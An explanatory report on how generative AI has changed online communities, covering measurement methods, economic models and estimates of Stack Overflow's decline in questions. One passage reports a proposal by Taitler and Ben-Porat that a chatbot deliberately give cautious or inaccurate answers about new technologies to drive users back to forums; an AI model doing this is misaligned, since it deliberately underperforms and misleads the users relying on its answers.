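# How generative AI has changed online communities: participation, moderation and trust

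## How online communities work, and how researchers measure a change in them

An online community is a group of people who exchange posts on a website under shared rules. Examples include the programmers who answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow, the members of a subreddit (a Reddit forum for a single topic), and the volunteers who write Wikipedia. The site's owner supplies the software, and the members supply the text, images and ratings, which are called user-generated content.

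On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model, which is software that produces text after training on a very large body of writing. Anyone with an internet connection could now get an immediate, fluent answer to the sort of question that people had long asked strangers on forums. They could also post that answer on a forum under their own name. The effect on communities is hard to measure, and the results depend a good deal on what researchers count and what they compare it with.

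### Who does the work

For example, a programmer whose script crashes on empty files posts the code and the error message on Stack Overflow, and two people reply. She tries both suggestions and marks the one that works as the accepted answer. Other members vote the question and the answers up or down, and each upvote earns the author reputation points, which unlock rights such as editing other people's posts. Three years later, a stranger with the same error finds the page through a search engine, fixes his script and leaves without posting anything. Members also elect some of their own as unpaid moderators, who delete the worst posts and suspend accounts.

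Askers and answerers need each other. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that answerers have little to contribute to without questions, and that unanswered questions are of little use to the asker or to later visitors. Asking requires recognising and describing a problem, while answering requires expertise, time, some confidence and a feel for the local rules, and gives the answerer practice and a reputation in return. Many members therefore settle into one role.

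A subreddit such as r/legaladvice works more loosely. A tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, people reply in the comments, and votes largely decide which replies a reader sees first. Reddit has no built-in mark for an accepted answer. Volunteer moderators write the subreddit's rules, remove comments that break them and ban the accounts responsible. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, sort subreddits by what would satisfy the person posting. In r/legaladvice that is a fact or a procedure. In r/GriefSupport it is another person who listens, and in r/knitting members mostly show each other their projects.

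Wikipedia's editors write articles together instead of answering questions. For example, an editor might add a sentence to an article and cite a newspaper. Another editor who watches that article might read the newspaper, find that it does not support the sentence, and undo the change. If the first editor objects, they debate the change on the article's discussion page. Administrators, who are experienced editors chosen by other editors, can delete pages and block accounts. Readers vastly outnumber editors, and new editors come from among the readers.

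All three sites run on unpaid labour, some of which ordinary visitors don't see. Volunteers have to find posts that may break the rules, judge them and act on them. The moderation load is the time and effort this takes.

### Two routes of influence

Chatbots can affect a community without being used in it. Substitution occurs when a person who would once have asked or read there asks a chatbot instead. The community loses the question and the answer that would have followed, because other people can't find them in a private chat.

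Chatbots can also affect a community from inside, when members post AI-written text, meaning text that a language model mostly produced, whoever posts it. Using a chatbot to tidy the grammar of a draft doesn't count. AI-written posts may be useful, because a chatbot can help a member who lacked the confidence or the English to answer. Kim and colleagues treat this as supporting participation rather than substituting for it. The posts may also be fluent but wrong, and moderators then have to deal with them.

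A site can have either problem without the other. A programming site could lose half its questions to chatbots while people still write every remaining post. A gardening forum, whose members come for the company, might lose nobody and still fill up with generated plant advice. When both happen at once, generated posts can replace those of the people who left and keep the monthly number of posts level.

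### What each count misses

Most of the evidence consists of counts, because websites record activity automatically. Each count leaves something out.

| Count | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or posts | Public requests and contributions | Who or what wrote them; questions that people took elsewhere |
| Answers or comments | Replies | Whether they are right; a fall may only reflect fewer questions to answer |
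| Edits (Wikipedia) | Every saved change to a page | Size and worth: a corrected comma counts the same as a new chapter, and so does undoing vandalism |
| Visits | Pages opened | Whether the reader found what they came for; readers who meet the site's content in a search summary or a chatbot's reply |
| Votes | Approval by members who bother to vote | Quality, if voters have left or if a wrong answer reads well |
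| Acceptance rate | Share of answers that askers mark as accepted | Askers who never come back to mark one; the rate also drops when each question draws more answers |
| Removals | Posts that moderators deleted | Rule-breaking posts that nobody noticed; whether a rise means worse posts or stricter moderators |

Removals are the hardest measure to interpret because they depend as much on what moderators do as on what people post. Many moderators of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, went on strike in the summer of 2023, so a drop in deletions during those weeks would be weak evidence that fewer bad posts arrived.

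Deletion also distorts the other counts. Stack Exchange periodically releases its public data, and Stack Overflow's *Learn More About Your Site with the SE Data Explorer. Here's How!* (2016) introduces a tool that lets anyone query them. But a researcher noted on the network's own discussion site, in *Is there some kind of statistics on the questions/answers/user accounts removal*, that members and moderators can delete questions, answers and whole accounts, so the public data are an incomplete record of what people did. The gap may also vary over time. In a copy downloaded in 2024, posts from 2022 have had about two years to be deleted, while posts from the week before the download have had only days, which would make a decline look smaller than it was.

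Automated accounts posted on Reddit long before ChatGPT, and *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) distinguishes 18 types, most of which post across several subreddits. A monthly total counts these accounts together with human users. To estimate how much of a total is AI-written, researchers use detectors. This software scores how likely a text is to come from a language model, and it also makes errors.

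### Difference-in-differences

A fall in posting on a site after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, since sites lose members for many reasons. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers need to know how many posts the site would have had without it, which nobody can observe. They usually get around this by using a natural experiment, a real event that changes conditions for some groups and not others, and comparing the two.

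Difference-in-differences is the standard method for measuring a change in an online community. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular design of its kind. The method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally.

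Suppose an affected site and a comparison site each receive 100 posts a day in the year before the chatbot. In the year after, the affected site receives 60 and the comparison site 80, so they keep 0.60 and 0.80 of their posts. Had the affected site followed the comparison site, it would have received 80 posts a day, so its relative fall is 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 25%. Its simple before-and-after fall of 40% would overstate the chatbot's effect because it includes a decline that both sites shared.

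Studies often report such a result in log points, the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. In the example, this is ln 0.60 − ln 0.80 = −0.288. Small changes in log points are close to percentage changes, but reading −0.288 as a 28.8% fall would overstate it. Converting it gives e^(−0.288) = 0.75, which is a 25% fall.

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel if the event had never happened, which economists call parallel trends. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) stress in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the groups can differ in size and character, as long as the gap between them would have stayed constant. Whether the gap would have stayed constant depends on the unit. Suppose the comparison site had started at 50 posts and dropped to 40. In percentages it fell by a fifth, as before, and the estimate is still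 25%. In absolute numbers it lost 10 posts, so the affected site should have had 90, and the estimate rises to a third. In general, the two sites cannot have parallel trends on both scales. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) prove in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the choice of scale is harmless essentially only when the event happens as if at random, when outcomes would have stayed stable without it, or when the population is a mixture of those two cases. None of these conditions fits websites very well, so a study of posting has to justify its choice of scale.

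### When the site was already shrinking

Now suppose the affected site had already been shrinking before the chatbot arrived, from 111 posts a day to 100 over the previous year, while the comparison site held steady at 100. Relative to the comparison site, it was shrinking by about 10% a year. If that trend had continued, the affected site would have had 80 × 0.90 = 72 posts a day after the release. It had 60, so the fall left to explain is 1 − 60/72, or 17%.

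The correction can go a long way in either direction:

| Affected site's earlier yearly change, relative to the comparison site | Posts expected without the chatbot | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 88 | 32% |
| None | 80 | 25% |
| 10% decline | 72 | 17% |
| 20% decline | 64 | 6% |
| 25% decline | 60 | 0% |

In the last row, the raw numbers are the same, 100 to 60 compared with 100 to 80, but the chatbot effect is zero. The correction assumes that the old trend would have continued at the same pace, which nobody can check either.

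Researchers usually plot both groups for some years before the event to check whether they were already drifting apart. Roth and colleagues recommend the plot but warn against relying on it, because two groups may run in parallel for years and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the event. In an example they take from earlier work, boys and girls grow at about the same rate until about age 13 and then diverge, but bar mitzvahs don't cause the difference. Noisy data can also hide a drift. If a test would detect a given steady drift only half the time, that drift will on average produce a false "effect" half the time, rather than in the 5% of cases researchers expect.

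A researcher can ask how much drift it would take to overturn a conclusion, rather than whether drift exists. Roth and colleagues want this to be routine. If the earlier drift was 10% a year, drift after the release would have to be about 2.7 times as fast, measured in log points, to account for the whole 25% estimate. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible. Ibrahim and Zaki also repeat their whole analysis at placebo dates, which are earlier dates when nothing happened.

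It is also hard to find a comparison group that chatbots haven't affected, because ChatGPT became available to nearly everybody at once. Studies therefore compare communities that a chatbot can easily replace with ones it can replace less easily, such as the hobby subreddits that Ibrahim and Zaki chose. If chatbots drew people away from the comparison site too, this method understates the fall on the affected site. For example, if the comparison site would have had 90 posts without chatbots instead of 80, the true fall on the affected site is 33%. The method overstates the fall if people who left the affected site moved to the comparison site.

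### Interrupted time series

Sometimes there is no sensible comparison group. An interrupted time series then uses the site's own past: the researcher fits a trend to the months before the event, extends it past the event, and compares it with what happened. In the usual equation,

posts = b0 + b1 × T + b2 × X + b3 × S

T is the number of months since the series began, X is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and S is the number of months since the event. The first two terms describe the trend before the event. b2 is the sudden jump or drop at the event, and b3 is the change in slope afterwards. Kim and colleagues fit an equation of this form to weekly data from Stack Overflow, with separate terms for each type of user.

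The invented site lost 11 posts in the year before the release, and extending that trend in a straight line gives 89 posts a year after the release. The site had 60, which is 33% fewer. That is about twice the 17% estimated with the comparison site after correcting for drift, because the interrupted time series counts the slump that hit both sites as part of the chatbot's effect.

The method came to this field from public health, among other places. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) teaches it using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which took effect on 10 January 2005, and hospital admissions for acute heart trouble, which should respond quickly. ChatGPT also has an exact release date, but its uptake was much slower. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within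 two years, according to a survey that Ibrahim and Zaki cite, so an effect might appear as a gradual change in the trend, with little sudden drop in December 2022. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to decide what shape of effect they expect before they see the data, because anyone who tries several shapes may find one that fits by chance.

Seasonal patterns can also mislead researchers. If posting follows the school year, it will differ between autumn and summer every year. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore compared December 2022 through May 2023 with the same six months a year earlier.

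Other events are harder to separate from the effect of generative AI. In June 2023 many subreddits restricted posting to protest the prices Reddit had announced for access to its data. In February 2024 Reddit licensed its content to Google, and in May 2024 Google began to roll out AI-written summaries above its search results, which may send readers to Reddit or make a visit unnecessary. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a control series that the event under study could not have affected. That helps with events that affect both series equally, such as a platform-wide outage. But the search changes most affect the communities that a chatbot could replace, so a comparison with knitting communities, for example, would not remove the effect of those changes.

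## What economic models predict

Economists use models to study why online communities changed after ChatGPT's release and where to expect the next change. A before-and-after comparison can show how much communities changed, but it can't answer those questions. Economists specify what people want and what they give up with each choice, then work out how everyone would behave. Most of the numbers are assumed, so the models are better at showing an effect's direction, and the conditions it needs, than its size.

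### How a busy forum can empty

A forum is more useful to each member when more people use it, because a question is more likely to get an answer. Economists call this a network effect. Each person who leaves makes the forum slightly less useful for everyone who stays.

For example, suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and each gets 1 point of value for every 100 members who take part, so a full forum is worth 10 points. Members also have a personal attachment to the forum, such as friends there or a liking for explaining things, worth between 0 and 4 points and spread evenly across the membership. Members stay if size and attachment together are worth at least as much as the chatbot, so everyone stays while the chatbot is worth 10 points or less. Then the company releases a version worth 10.2 points, and each month members decide whether to stay based on how many people took part the month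 before.

| Month | Members taking part | Points from the forum's size | Attachment needed to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 950 | 9.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 825 | 8.25 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 512 | 5.12 | 5.08 (nobody has this much) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10.20 |

In this model, a 2% improvement in the chatbot empties the forum in four months. Only 50 members prefer the new chatbot to the full forum, and the other 950 end up worse off or no better off. Withdrawing the new version wouldn't bring members back, because an empty forum offers them only their attachment to it. The chatbot's value would have to fall below 4 points before anyone posted again.

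This forum collapses because size matters more than attachment. If size were worth at most 2 points and attachment ranged from 0 to 12, the forum would lose about 20 members when the chatbot improved from 2 points to 2.2, and then stop shrinking. Real forums have some members who would post whatever happened, so a real forum that collapsed would end up nearly empty.

In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024), Taitler and Ben-Porat add a network effect to a model of one forum and one chatbot. In one of their examples, the forum works well until about 80% of people use the chatbot, and is almost worthless beyond that. If 70% or fewer start with the chatbot, everyone soon returns to the forum, but if 80% or more do, almost everyone ends up using the chatbot. Two similar forums could therefore have opposite outcomes. However, the chatbot in this example gets no further training, so its answers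 become outdated. Running the formulas for about a dozen rounds brings people back to the forum, so the shift to the chatbot is temporary unless the company updates it.

### Chatbots that depend on the forum

Companies train chatbots partly on forum posts. A chatbot can't learn from posts written after its training, such as those about a new programming package, so it gradually becomes less useful. Taitler and Ben-Porat assume that a chatbot's value falls every round until the company pays to retrain it, and that the company picks the training dates that earn it the most.

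In their main example the chatbot is worth 3 points just after training and loses half its value each round. The forum is worth 1 point if everyone uses it and nothing if nobody does. Everyone starts with the chatbot. After that, the share of people who choose it is

share = e^C / (e^C + e^F)

where C and F are what the chatbot and the forum were worth in the previous round. In round 2 this gives e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. If the company never trains the chatbot again, the formulas produce these figures:

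| Round | Share using the chatbot | Average value that round | Total so far | Total if only the forum existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.43 | 4.43 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.64 | 5.07 | 3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.37 | 5.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.34 | 5.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

By round 7, people have received less in total than they would have if the chatbot had never existed. Part of the loss comes from poor choices, since 38% still use a chatbot that is by then worth about 0.05 points. But the problem can also arise when everyone picks whichever option was better last time. An empty forum is worth nothing, so even a badly outdated chatbot is worth more, and nobody gains by being the first to return. The company then has no reason to pay for training. The paper's title refers to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can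 make everybody's journey longer.

In the main example, though, the company earns most by training in seven of the 20 rounds, and its users are then better off than they would be with the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove only that the most profitable schedule can harm users. The harm comes from long gaps between training runs, so they work out how a regulator could limit the gaps.

Their model also assumes that training restores the chatbot to full quality however few people still post, which leaves out an important effect. In *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (2025), Taitler and Ben-Porat model how fewer posts mean less fresh data, which makes the chatbot worse. They propose that the chatbot give deliberately cautious or inaccurate answers about new technologies, so that people go back to the forums and write posts that can be used to train it.

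*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds the same dependence into a broader model. It distinguishes general knowledge, which everyone can use, from knowledge of one's own situation. In the paper's example, an engineer who tracks down a rare bug gains mainly by getting her own system running again. A clear explanation on Stack Overflow would help many other developers but bring her very little.

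Suppose she has an AI system that gives good advice about her particular system. She puts less effort into understanding the bug, and so adds less to what everyone knows. Advice about a particular case is also worth less to people who lack the general knowledge to use it, which makes effort less rewarding for the next person. In the model, general knowledge changes from one period to the next as follows:

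1/X(next) = S + 1/(X + k × N × e)

X is the community's stock of general knowledge, e is each person's effort, N is the number of people who share what they learn, k is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and S is how fast knowledge becomes obsolete as the world changes. If X is 5 and S is 0.1, the community has to add 5 units per period to keep its stock at 5. With no effort, the stock falls to 3.3 after one period and 2.5 after two.

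Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The critical elasticity is 4, which means that a 10% lower reward reduces effort by about a third. Below that elasticity, more accurate AI shrinks the stock of knowledge, but the stock settles at a lower level. Above it, the stock always falls to zero once AI accuracy passes a certain level, and the change is abrupt. In both cases, welfare first rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate. For very large communities with elastic effort, the accuracy that maximizes welfare is more than 80% of the level at which knowledge collapses, which leaves little room for error.

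One of Kallel and El Louadi's main criticisms in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) is that Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity. Professional standards and years of compulsory training may keep doctors' effort from falling very far, but forum volunteers have no such obligations, so the elasticity could well be higher for them. Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI may produce general knowledge, and that people may use the time they save to solve harder problems and share the solutions. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI-generated data, and find that the stock of general knowledge then stops falling at some level above zero. Kallel and El Louadi add that a fall in public questions needn't mean knowledge is being lost, since people may be working through the same problems in private chats and company wikis.

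The two approaches also differ on how often companies should train their models. In Taitler and Ben-Porat's model, users do best when the company trains in every round. But Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI that learns from its users can't reliably improve their learning if it updates too quickly. Systems that draw on one topic or one local group do better, which is an argument for keeping specialised communities separate.

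### Effort as a signal

Readers can't check every post, so they use shortcuts. Before chatbots, a long, clear, fluent answer usually meant that someone had spent time on it, and people who knew the subject could write one more easily than people who didn't.

Suppose a post takes three minutes to read, a good one saves the reader ten minutes, and one post in five is good. The average post then saves two minutes, so reading at random takes more time than it saves. But if only people with something useful to offer bother to write long explanations, readers can open the long posts and ignore the rest. Once a chatbot lets anyone produce a long explanation in seconds, perhaps only one long post in five is good, and length no longer helps readers find the good ones.

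Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, models readers who sometimes notice how much effort went into a message, and are more likely to notice when the effort was greater. Generative AI makes them less likely to notice. In his simplest example, halving readers' ability to notice effort cuts the share of good messages they recognise to a quarter, because careful writers also respond by putting in less effort. If most messages are worth reading anyway, readers don't need this signal and lose nothing. By this reasoning, a small forum of experts is at less risk than a large open one.

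The best evidence for this comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post short tasks and workers bid for them. Before chatbots became common, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Afterwards, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market with no written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

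In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what employers on the same site relied on instead. After the site introduced a tool that wrote applications in April 2023, the correlation between tailoring an application and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between the worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22%. They found no change in total hiring. If Stack Overflow readers come to rely on reputation points in the same way, they will tend to favour established members over newcomers.

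### Cheaper writing could bring in more people

Generative AI can make writing a better signal of some people's expertise. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors made 4–9% larger errors in judging expertise when the writers could use ChatGPT. But they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately, because ChatGPT helped the experts in that group more than the non-experts. A knowledgeable person who writes poor English may look ignorant on a forum, and a chatbot can correct that impression.

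When writing takes less effort, people should also write more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Scientists who appeared to start using a language model went on to post more papers than similar scientists who didn't. The gain was 43–89%, depending on the field, for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24–46% for those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The scientists chose whether to use AI, so some of the gain may come from other differences between those who did and those who didn't. More complex prose was linked to a lower chance of publication among the AI-assisted papers, but to a higher chance among the others. Scientists need to publish for their careers and most forum members don't need to post for theirs, so a similar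 jump in answers is far from certain.

A website loses readers to chatbots at the same time as its writers save effort. Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, puts both into one formula:

new supply = old supply / ((1 − h) × (1 + q))

Here h is the proportion of the writing cost that AI removes, and q measures how good the chatbot is, with q/(1 + q) of readers leaving for it. If q is 0.5, a third of readers leave. Supply then falls by 17% if AI cuts the cost of writing by 20%, and rises by 33% if AI cuts it by half. In general, supply rises only if the proportion of cost saved is larger than the proportion of readers lost.

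An increase in posts may not raise their quality, because making writing easier also brings in people with less to offer. Krasowski finds that weak AI lowers the average quality of what people read and that sufficiently good AI raises it. The formula also assumes that writers care about the size of their audience. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) applies similar reasoning to free software, whose maintainers often depend on attention from users. AI makes the software easier to write, but users who work through an AI agent give the maintainers less attention. In the model, the total supply of free software falls as a result.

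### Testable predictions

Researchers can check the following predictions against data:

- Questions should fall most on topics where chatbots answer well, such as common errors in popular programming languages. They should fall least on new or obscure topics.
- Communities should lose less if their members want company or first-hand experience. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, expect people to keep an advantage there, as well as on questions where the answer depends on context.
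- The remaining questions should be harder on average. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) cites research that found this on Stack Overflow. This doesn't mean that people ask more hard questions. If a site has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and chatbots take 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, the hard share rises from 40% to 70% while the number of hard questions falls.
- If network effects are strong, losses should speed up and spread to questions that chatbots answer badly, because the people who could answer them have left. If they are weak, the decline should level off.
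- Length and polish should become worse guides to which posts are good, and readers should rely more on the author's reputation.
- There should be more answers from novices and second-language speakers if lower writing costs matter most. There may be fewer if readers respond by ignoring people without a reputation.
- If chatbots depend on public posts, they should do worse on topics that arose after the relevant forum emptied. This is the hardest prediction to test, because companies may get the same knowledge from other sources.

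## The fall in posting on Stack Overflow

Chatbots would be expected to damage Stack Overflow more than other online communities, because its members mostly want working code and chatbots are good at writing it. People asked 99.3% fewer questions on the site in July 2026 than in its busiest month. But the number of questions had been falling for years before ChatGPT's release, and it is hard to tell how much of the drop chatbots caused.

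### Question counts since 2014

Stack Overflow members posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's highest monthly total, and 1,442 in July 2026, a drop from about 6,700 a day to about 47. The figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, the public tool for querying the site's database. A developer, Daniel Lockyer, posted a chart of them in August 2026, and PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, listed the numbers.

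| Year | Questions | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 | |
| 2018 | 1,876,061 | −14% over two years |
| 2019 | 1,755,877 | −6% |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | +6% |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −28% over two years |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41% |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73% |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

The rise in 2020 came with the pandemic. Since 2022 the yearly number of questions has fallen faster every year, and all of 2025 brought fewer questions than an average month of 2016. In 2026 the monthly count fell from 2,910 in January to 1,076 in June, then rose to 1,442 in July, which is too small a change to tell whether the count has stopped falling. Models in which each departure makes a forum less useful to everyone else predict a fall that speeds up, but chatbots also got better every year, which would have the same effect.

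The count leaves out deleted questions. Old questions have had longer to disappear, so the true fall since 2014 is probably steeper than 99.3%. Deletion also affects the counts for recent months. According to PPC Land, Wikipedia's article on the site reported a fall of 78% between December 2024 and December 2025, while the August 2026 data showed a fall of 81.5% for the same period. If deletion explains the gap, about one in six of the December 2025 questions disappeared within months.

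The count also leaves out answers and readers. The site still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which people can use without adding to the count. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated how many readers the site lost in the first months after ChatGPT's release. They predicted its traffic using a weighted mix of other popular websites whose traffic had closely matched Stack Overflow's before the release. By March 2023 the site had about a million fewer visitors a day than predicted, a loss equal to 12% of its earlier traffic.

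### Comparison with four other sites

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) used difference-in-differences to estimate how many posts Stack Overflow lost because of ChatGPT. They tracked the weekly total of questions and answers from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, which covered 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and 25 after it.

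They compared it with four sites that work in much the same way but whose users were less likely to switch to a chatbot. Two were mathematics sites, Mathematics Stack Exchange for university-level questions and MathOverflow for research. They chose these because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams. The other two were programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, so most programmers there needed a VPN, software that hides a user's location, to reach it.

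Their main equation is

log(posts) = site + week + β × (Stack Overflow after the release)

The site term accounts for lasting differences in size, and the week term for anything that affected all five sites at once, such as Christmas. β is the extra change on Stack Overflow, estimated at −0.163 log points, or an average fall of 15% over the 25 weeks. The standard error is 0.058, so the data are compatible with a fall of between about 5% and 24%. Questions alone fell by 10%, an estimate just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so answers must have fallen further.

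The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated it week by week and found a steady decline in posting that began about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023.

The researchers call their 25% estimate a lower bound. Some mathematicians and some people in Russia and China did use ChatGPT, so the comparison sites probably lost posts to it too, which makes the estimate too small. AI-written answers that escaped Stack Overflow's ban of December 2022 would also hide part of the fall in human posts. The decline continued after the study ended, and by May 2024 Stack Overflow had about 30,000 posts a week, half as many as two years earlier. The researchers didn't extend their comparison to that date because better models had by then reached Russia and China and could do mathematics, so the comparison sites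 were no longer a good guide to what would have happened without chatbots.

However, 25% is a lower bound only if nothing else drove people away from Stack Overflow in particular during those months. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that comparing it with other websites doesn't remove the effect of other events that affected only Stack Overflow, so 25% could be too high. The Russian site is also an awkward comparison for 2022 because the invasion of Ukraine visibly disrupted posting there. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that their results hold without the Russian and Chinese sites, but that leaves only the two mathematics sites for comparison.

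The fall was larger for popular programming languages. The comparison sites label their topics differently, so the researchers instead fitted a trend to posts about each of 69 languages and tested whether it changed after ChatGPT's release. Python and JavaScript were among the languages that fell most. Languages with more projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, tended to fall further (correlation −0.45). ChatGPT's training data included code from GitHub, so it had probably learned those languages best. Popular languages also have more old answers on Stack Overflow, which might make new questions unnecessary, but that had been true for years and wouldn't cause a sudden change at the end of 2022. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on graphics cards, rose slightly, perhaps because more people wanted to build AI software.

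Researchers also checked whether ChatGPT users were the ones posting less. In Stack Overflow's survey of 89,184 developers in May 2023, ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week than otherwise similar developers who didn't use it, which is a small difference. But the survey mostly reached people who were still active on the site, so it would have missed many who had left.

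### Comparison with the site's own past

Burtch and colleagues avoided the problem of finding similar websites by comparing Stack Overflow with itself a year earlier. They counted daily questions on the 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 and from October 2021 to mid-March 2022.

For example, suppose a topic received 100 questions a day before 30 November 2021 and 95 after it. A year later, it received 90 a day before ChatGPT's release and 70 after it. Questions fell to 95% of their earlier rate in the first winter and to 78% in the second, so the estimated fall is 1 − 0.78/0.95, or about 18%. The Christmas lull cancels out because it happens every year.

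Ibrahim and Zaki object that comparing communities with themselves a year earlier doesn't control for long-running trends. The comparison does cancel out a steady decline, which would lower the later weeks of both winters equally, but not a decline that sped up during 2022. Burtch and colleagues found no significant difference between the two years in the weeks before the release, which makes a large acceleration before then unlikely.

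*The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement* (2023), an early version of the study, estimated that questions on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 18% over the four months after ChatGPT's release. Gordon Burtch, who co-wrote the study, put the fall at about 15% in a 2024 talk on the published version.

Xue and colleagues changed their estimate much more, from an average fall in questions of 2.6% in *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (2023), a conference paper, to 14% in the journal version, *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2026). In the journal version, the fall reaches 28% by May 2023. Ibrahim and Zaki classify the study's comparison as one within Stack Overflow, so the estimate will be too small if chatbots also drew questions away from the comparison group. Because the estimate rose more than fivefold between versions,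 it is unwise to rely much on either number alone.

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions and answers | Four other sites | 15% on average, 25% by late April 2023 |
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions only | Four other sites | 10% on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Questions on 50 popular topics | The same topics a year earlier | 15–18% over about four months |
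| Xue and colleagues | Questions | Within Stack Overflow | 14% on average (2.6% in the 2023 version), 28% by May 2023 |

Apart from the 2.6%, these estimates are fairly close, and each method has a different weakness. Problems specific to Stack Overflow would distort the comparison with other sites. A slump in programming that winter would distort the comparison with the previous year, but the comparison with the Chinese and Russian programming sites would remove some of that distortion. Separate errors are unlikely to have all produced a fall of 10–18% in the first months. The moderators' strike of summer 2023 can't have caused the fall, because it began after the periods these estimates cover.

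### How much the earlier decline explains

Stack Overflow users were asking fewer questions long before ChatGPT was released. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) describes low user retention and falling contributions as long-standing problems that ChatGPT made worse. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Dror Poleg, who tracks the monthly number of questions, warns against attributing all of the decline since 2022 to generative AI.

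The earlier decline explains little of the drop in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that weekly posts fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or by roughly 7,000 a year, and then by 20,000 in those six months. The old trend would account for about 3,500 of that, or around a sixth. An earlier version of their study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used data from 2019 onwards and gave each of the five sites its own straight-line trend. It estimated a fall of 15.6%, almost the same as in the published version.

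The earlier decline matters more over longer periods, and how much of the drop it explains depends on how you extend it. The table below compares the actual number of questions with three projections of that decline. The last column gives the share of the drop between 2022 and 2025 that each projection would explain.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of the drop explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual questions | 789,000 | 399,000 | 109,000 | |
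| 8% fewer each year, the average for 2016–2022 | 1,231,000 | 1,134,000 | 1,045,000 | 24% |
| 15% fewer each year, the average for 2020–2022 | 1,134,000 | 962,000 | 817,000 | 42% |
| 259,000 fewer each year, the average for 2020–2022 | 1,077,000 | 817,000 | 558,000 | 63% |

The last row probably overstates how much of the fall the earlier decline explains, because it starts from the pandemic high of 2020. A straight line that steep would reach zero in early 2028, yet it still predicts five times as many questions in 2025 as people asked.

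Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this calculation more carefully in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. They fitted an interrupted time series model to 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages, asked from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. By the end of November 2025, the number of questions was about 80% lower than if the earlier trend had continued. Questions fell in all 30 languages, and fastest in those with the most questions before the release. The size of a language's archive accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how fast questions fell.

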